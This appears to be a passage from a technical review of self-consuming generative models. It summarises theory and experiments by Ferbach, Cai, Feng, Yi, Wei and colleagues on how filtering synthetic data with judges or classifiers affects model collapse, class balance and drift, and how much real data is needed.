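Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out the general theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Their motivating example is Midjourney, an image service that shows users four pictures per prompt. The pictures users choose to enlarge have ended up in a public dataset that later generators can learn from.

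In their model, the judge sees K samples and picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward of sample x. The next generator trains only on the picks. When K is large, its distribution is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under pₜ)

Each round shifts the distribution towards high-reward samples. If one sample's reward is one unit higher than another's, its frequency relative to the other grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) each round. The shift is smaller when K is small, because no sample can become more than K times as common in one round.

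Ferbach and colleagues proved that this process uses up all variation in reward. Let A be the average of exp(r) in the current round, V its variance, and r* the highest reward within the first generator's reach. In each round, A rises by at least

((K − 1) / K) · V / exp(r*)

A can never exceed exp(r*), so its increases must shrink to zero, which requires V to shrink to zero too. In the end, every sample has the maximum reward. If the first generator produced such samples with positive probability, the final distribution is the original one restricted to them, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

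Mixing in real data changes the result. Suppose there are λ selected synthetic samples for every real one, and the first generator matches the real data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every later round

KL(pₜ ‖ real data) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The proof also shows that no kind of sample can become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as in the real data, a limit that is easier to interpret. When each choice is between two samples and there is one synthetic sample for every two real ones, the limit is a factor of two. The condition on λ requires the synthetic share to be below 1/K, so with four pictures to choose from, the guarantee covers only training sets that are less than a quarter synthetic. The average of exp(r) still exceeds its level in the real data,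 so selection keeps some of its effect.

### Classifier confidence as the reward

One experiment by Ferbach and colleagues comes close to repeated entropy filtering because its reward was based on a classifier's confidence. They started with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and a VGG11 classifier with 92.39% accuracy on real test images scored them. The researchers then selected 2,500 for retraining. The reward was 15 times the probability of the top class, which gave an image with confidence 0.99 about four times the weight of one with confidence 0.90.

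This reward is defined the same way for every class, but the class proportions drifted further apart over successive rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Precision rose, so by that measure the individual images became more realistic. But FID became much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the uneven class proportions. Three independent runs gave similar curves.

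With two real images for every selected synthetic one in the training data, the class proportions stayed roughly even. Precision still rose, and FID changed far less. The theoretical bound cannot explain this stability. If each generated image took part in one comparison, K was 20, and the bound would require synthetic images to make up less than 5% of the training data, but they made up a third. Real data therefore seem to stabilize training more than the theory can guarantee, at least on CIFAR-10.

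When a classifier filters its own training data in this way, some classes could become scarce even though the individual samples pass every check. Ferbach and colleagues did not train a classifier on the selected images, so they did not measure any loss of accuracy. They also used the same judge throughout. Retraining the judge on the selected images would give it more examples of the classes it was already confident about, which could widen the gap between the classes' acceptance rates.

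### A judge fitted once on real images

A fixed classifier can also help a generator avoid collapse. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of diffusion models that learn partly from their predecessors' output. Before the loop starts, their method extracts features of real images from the middle of the first diffusion model's network. It then trains a probing classifier, a simple softmax model, to predict an image's class from these features. Both the feature extractor and the probe stay fixed afterwards.

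In each round, Latent Space Filtering pools the real images with the synthetic images from all generations so far, and trains the next model on a fixed number of the highest-scoring images. An image's score is the probability the probe gives to its own label, the same measure Al Rayhan's filter used.

On MNIST, the scores tended to fall with each synthetic generation, as a classifier trained only on real data became less confident on images that moved further from that data. This supports a version of the first premise for repeated training. An earlier method that scored whole batches by how distinct the classes' features were worked no better than random selection.

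Cai and colleagues also present a theorem that links falling confidence to classes becoming harder to separate, but it can't be correct as stated. If two classes coincide completely, the average confidence must be 0.5, but the theorem gives an upper limit of 0.125 when the noise variance is 1. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

They ran five generations on MNIST, on the face dataset CelebA and on CIFAR-10, usually with 1,000 training images per generation.

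| Training images in each round | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Newest synthetic images only | Collapse |
| 70% synthetic, 30% new real | Slower decline |
| All images accumulated so far | Stable, but the training set keeps growing |
| Random selection from the accumulated images | Stable |
| Highest-scoring accumulated images | Stable, with lower FID than random selection on MNIST and CelebA; on CIFAR-10, similar FID, higher precision and lower recall |

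Compared with random selection, the filter moderately improved results on two datasets and traded variety for fidelity on the third. Some of that improvement may have come from keeping more real images rather than better synthetic ones, since the pool contained both and, in a test on MNIST, the filter kept a larger share of real images than random selection did. This is useful for data collected from the web, where nobody knows which images are real, but in a closed loop the developer knows and can simply keep the real ones. Filtering a pool of only synthetic images would show how well the probe distinguishes good synthetic images from bad ones.

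A classifier that checks its own data can follow this method by saving a copy trained only on real images and using that copy as the judge. This takes few resources. The probe in the CelebA experiment had about 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million for the diffusion model. But a fixed judge becomes outdated if the task changes, and Cai and colleagues list new classes as a limitation.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

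No judge is perfect, so it matters how many mistakes a useful one can make. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer this for a single round with two classes. Let p be the share of generated samples with a wrong label, φ the share of correctly labelled samples that the judge passes, and ψ the share of mislabelled samples that it passes. With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the samples that pass becomes perfectly accurate if

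p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above this breakdown point. The condition is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A judge that passes 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.8, so it could rescue a dataset in which almost four-fifths of the labels were wrong. Without a filter, ψ equals φ and the breakdown point is 0.5.

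The theory allows for this much label error because it treats all samples with the same true and assigned labels as interchangeable, so the errors are spread evenly and the correct labels outnumber them. It does not cover systematic errors, such as nearly every seven with a crossbar being labeled "one". Wrong labels are then the majority among those sevens, even when they are rare overall.

In simulations with limited data and a judge whose boundary was 15 degrees off, accuracy peaked at around 10,000 selected samples and fell with more. This is probably because a larger set reduces random error but lets the new classifier learn the judge's mistakes more precisely.

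Feng and colleagues then tested whether a model can select the best of its own answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of them, but the model's own probabilities did not help identify it. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was within 1% for only 19.2% of the matrices.

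A new model trained on 10 million generated answers did worse than the generator when no outside judge filtered them. With a judge that passed all the right answers and a random share of the wrong ones, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of around 0.65, which corresponds to letting through about 54% of the wrong answers.

Self-selection did work on news summaries. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of articles and had it summarise all of them. A new model trained on the summaries that Llama-2 considered most probable did better than the original. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting with Llama-3 was about as good as selecting at random. A model's skill at the task is therefore a poor guide to its value as a filter. That value depends on the ratio ψ/φ for the samples being filtered, which a developer can estimate before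 training by checking a small number of them by hand.

Feng and colleagues attribute the success of self-selection to the extra articles, which were real and added new information. New real photographs similarly add information when a classifier assigns pseudo-labels to them. A classifier that selects among generated images lacks this source of information unless the generator learned from data the classifier has not seen. If the classifier also assigned the labels, as in Wang and colleagues' method, every label matches its top class and passes the check, so ψ equals φ.

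### Where repeated verification ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, extended the theory to many rounds of filtering for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The judge has its own weights and rejects any synthetic example too far from what they predict. One round of filtering can bring the model closer to the true weights if the judge's bias is small. Over many rounds, with enough synthetic data, the model converges to the judge's weights, even if they are wrong. A stricter judge speeds up convergence but does not change the weights the model converges to.

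Their simplest case, estimating an average, shows both effects. Suppose the true value is 0, but a small real sample gives an estimate of −0.6. The generator draws numbers from a Gaussian with the current estimate as its mean and a standard deviation of 1. The judge keeps those between −1 and 3, and their average becomes the next estimate. With unlimited synthetic samples, the estimates are

−0.60, −0.04, 0.26, 0.45, 0.59, 0.68, …

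and they approach 1, the midpoint of the judge's interval. After one round the estimate is nearly perfect. After five it is worse than at the start. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that the filter works.

Yi and colleagues also proved that the estimate does not converge under a one-sided rule. If the judge rejects only numbers below −1, the estimate rises without limit, but more and more slowly, because fewer numbers fall below the cut-off. An entropy filter is similarly one-sided, since it never rejects a sample for being too easy to classify. Images cannot change without limit, but the result suggests that repeated entropy filtering would push a generator towards examples of each class that are easier and easier to classify.

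Yi and colleagues tested the predictions on MNIST with a VAE trained on only 500 real digits. They filtered its samples with a network trained to tell real digits from synthetic ones, using all 60,000 real training images. In each round they kept the top 10% of the samples of each digit. They selected within each digit because the digits that are easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set.

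FID improved quickly for about 15 rounds and then levelled off. After 40 rounds, the best model had an FID of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a VAE trained on all the real images. A second measure, based on how well the VAE accounts for real digits, began to worsen after about ten rounds in some cases. Without a judge, the images deteriorated badly. Judges trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest could make the generator worse.

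This experiment offers little support for self-verification, despite the impressive improvement, because the judge was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator. Filtering passed on some of the information from those images. A classifier trained on the same few images as the generator has much less information to pass on.

### A judge that learns from its own selections

Suppose that in the averaging example the model is its own judge and keeps only numbers within 1 of its current estimate. The numbers it rejects are spread evenly on both sides, so on average the next estimate equals the current one and doesn't move towards the true value. Random errors still accumulate. With 100 accepted numbers per round, the estimate's standard deviation around its starting point is 0.54 after 100 rounds, compared with 1.0 without a filter. The table shows what happens to an initial estimate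 of −0.6 when the true value is 0 and the judge keeps only numbers in an interval around the judge's centre.

| Judge | Centre of the interval | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased outside judge | 0 | 0 |
| Biased outside judge | 1 | 1 |
| Saved copy of the first model | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Current model | The latest estimate | Wanders at random from −0.6 |

The first three rows apply when the number of accepted samples grows each round, so that random errors fade. A saved copy of a classifier can therefore keep the process from drifting, but only outside information can correct the classifier's original mistakes. A judge that updates itself doesn't prevent drift either.

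The drift may also be systematic instead of random. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a judge whose preferences move towards whatever the generator produces. The judges in the paper are people influenced by what they see, but a classifier retrained on its own selections is a reasonable analogy. If the judge's preferences are fixed, the samples with the highest reward eventually dominate the output. If the preferences change and there is no real data, any kind of sample can dominate, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator's output and the judge's preferences. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds a related weakness, that retraining without regularisation is unstable under small changes to the rewards.

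Wei and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a judge that initially preferred aeroplanes. Without real data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the judge initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. This is weak evidence about the effect of changing the judge's preferences, because they moved only 1% of the way towards the current output in each round. A fixed preference for aeroplanes would probably have had much the same effect, as it did when Ferbach and colleagues rewarded aeroplanes directly.

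The closest experiment with a classifier is by Zhang and colleagues, but the share of synthetic data also grew during their runs, so the effect of updating the judge can't be isolated. A direct test would run the same loop twice, once with a saved classifier as the judge and once with the latest one.

Real data also stabilised the moving judge. When 90% of each training set was real and balanced, the classes stayed close to equal whichever class the judge preferred at first. Wei and colleagues proved that enough real data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but under the experiment's settings, their proof would apply only if fewer than one image in ten billion were synthetic. As with the bound of Ferbach and colleagues, the proportion of synthetic data that works in practice is far higher than the proven limit, and only experiments can determine it.

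The choice of real data also matters. In another test with a judge that first preferred aeroplanes, Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. When evenly balanced real images made up half of the training data, all four classes fell short after 20 rounds, at 5.9% to 7.7%. Raising the real share to 80% brought them to between 9.7% and 11.3%. A real share of one third was also enough when they selected the real images to favour the classes at risk, which then each made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. A developer with few real images could apply the same idea to an entropy filter by measuring each class's acceptance rate and adding real examples where it is lowest.
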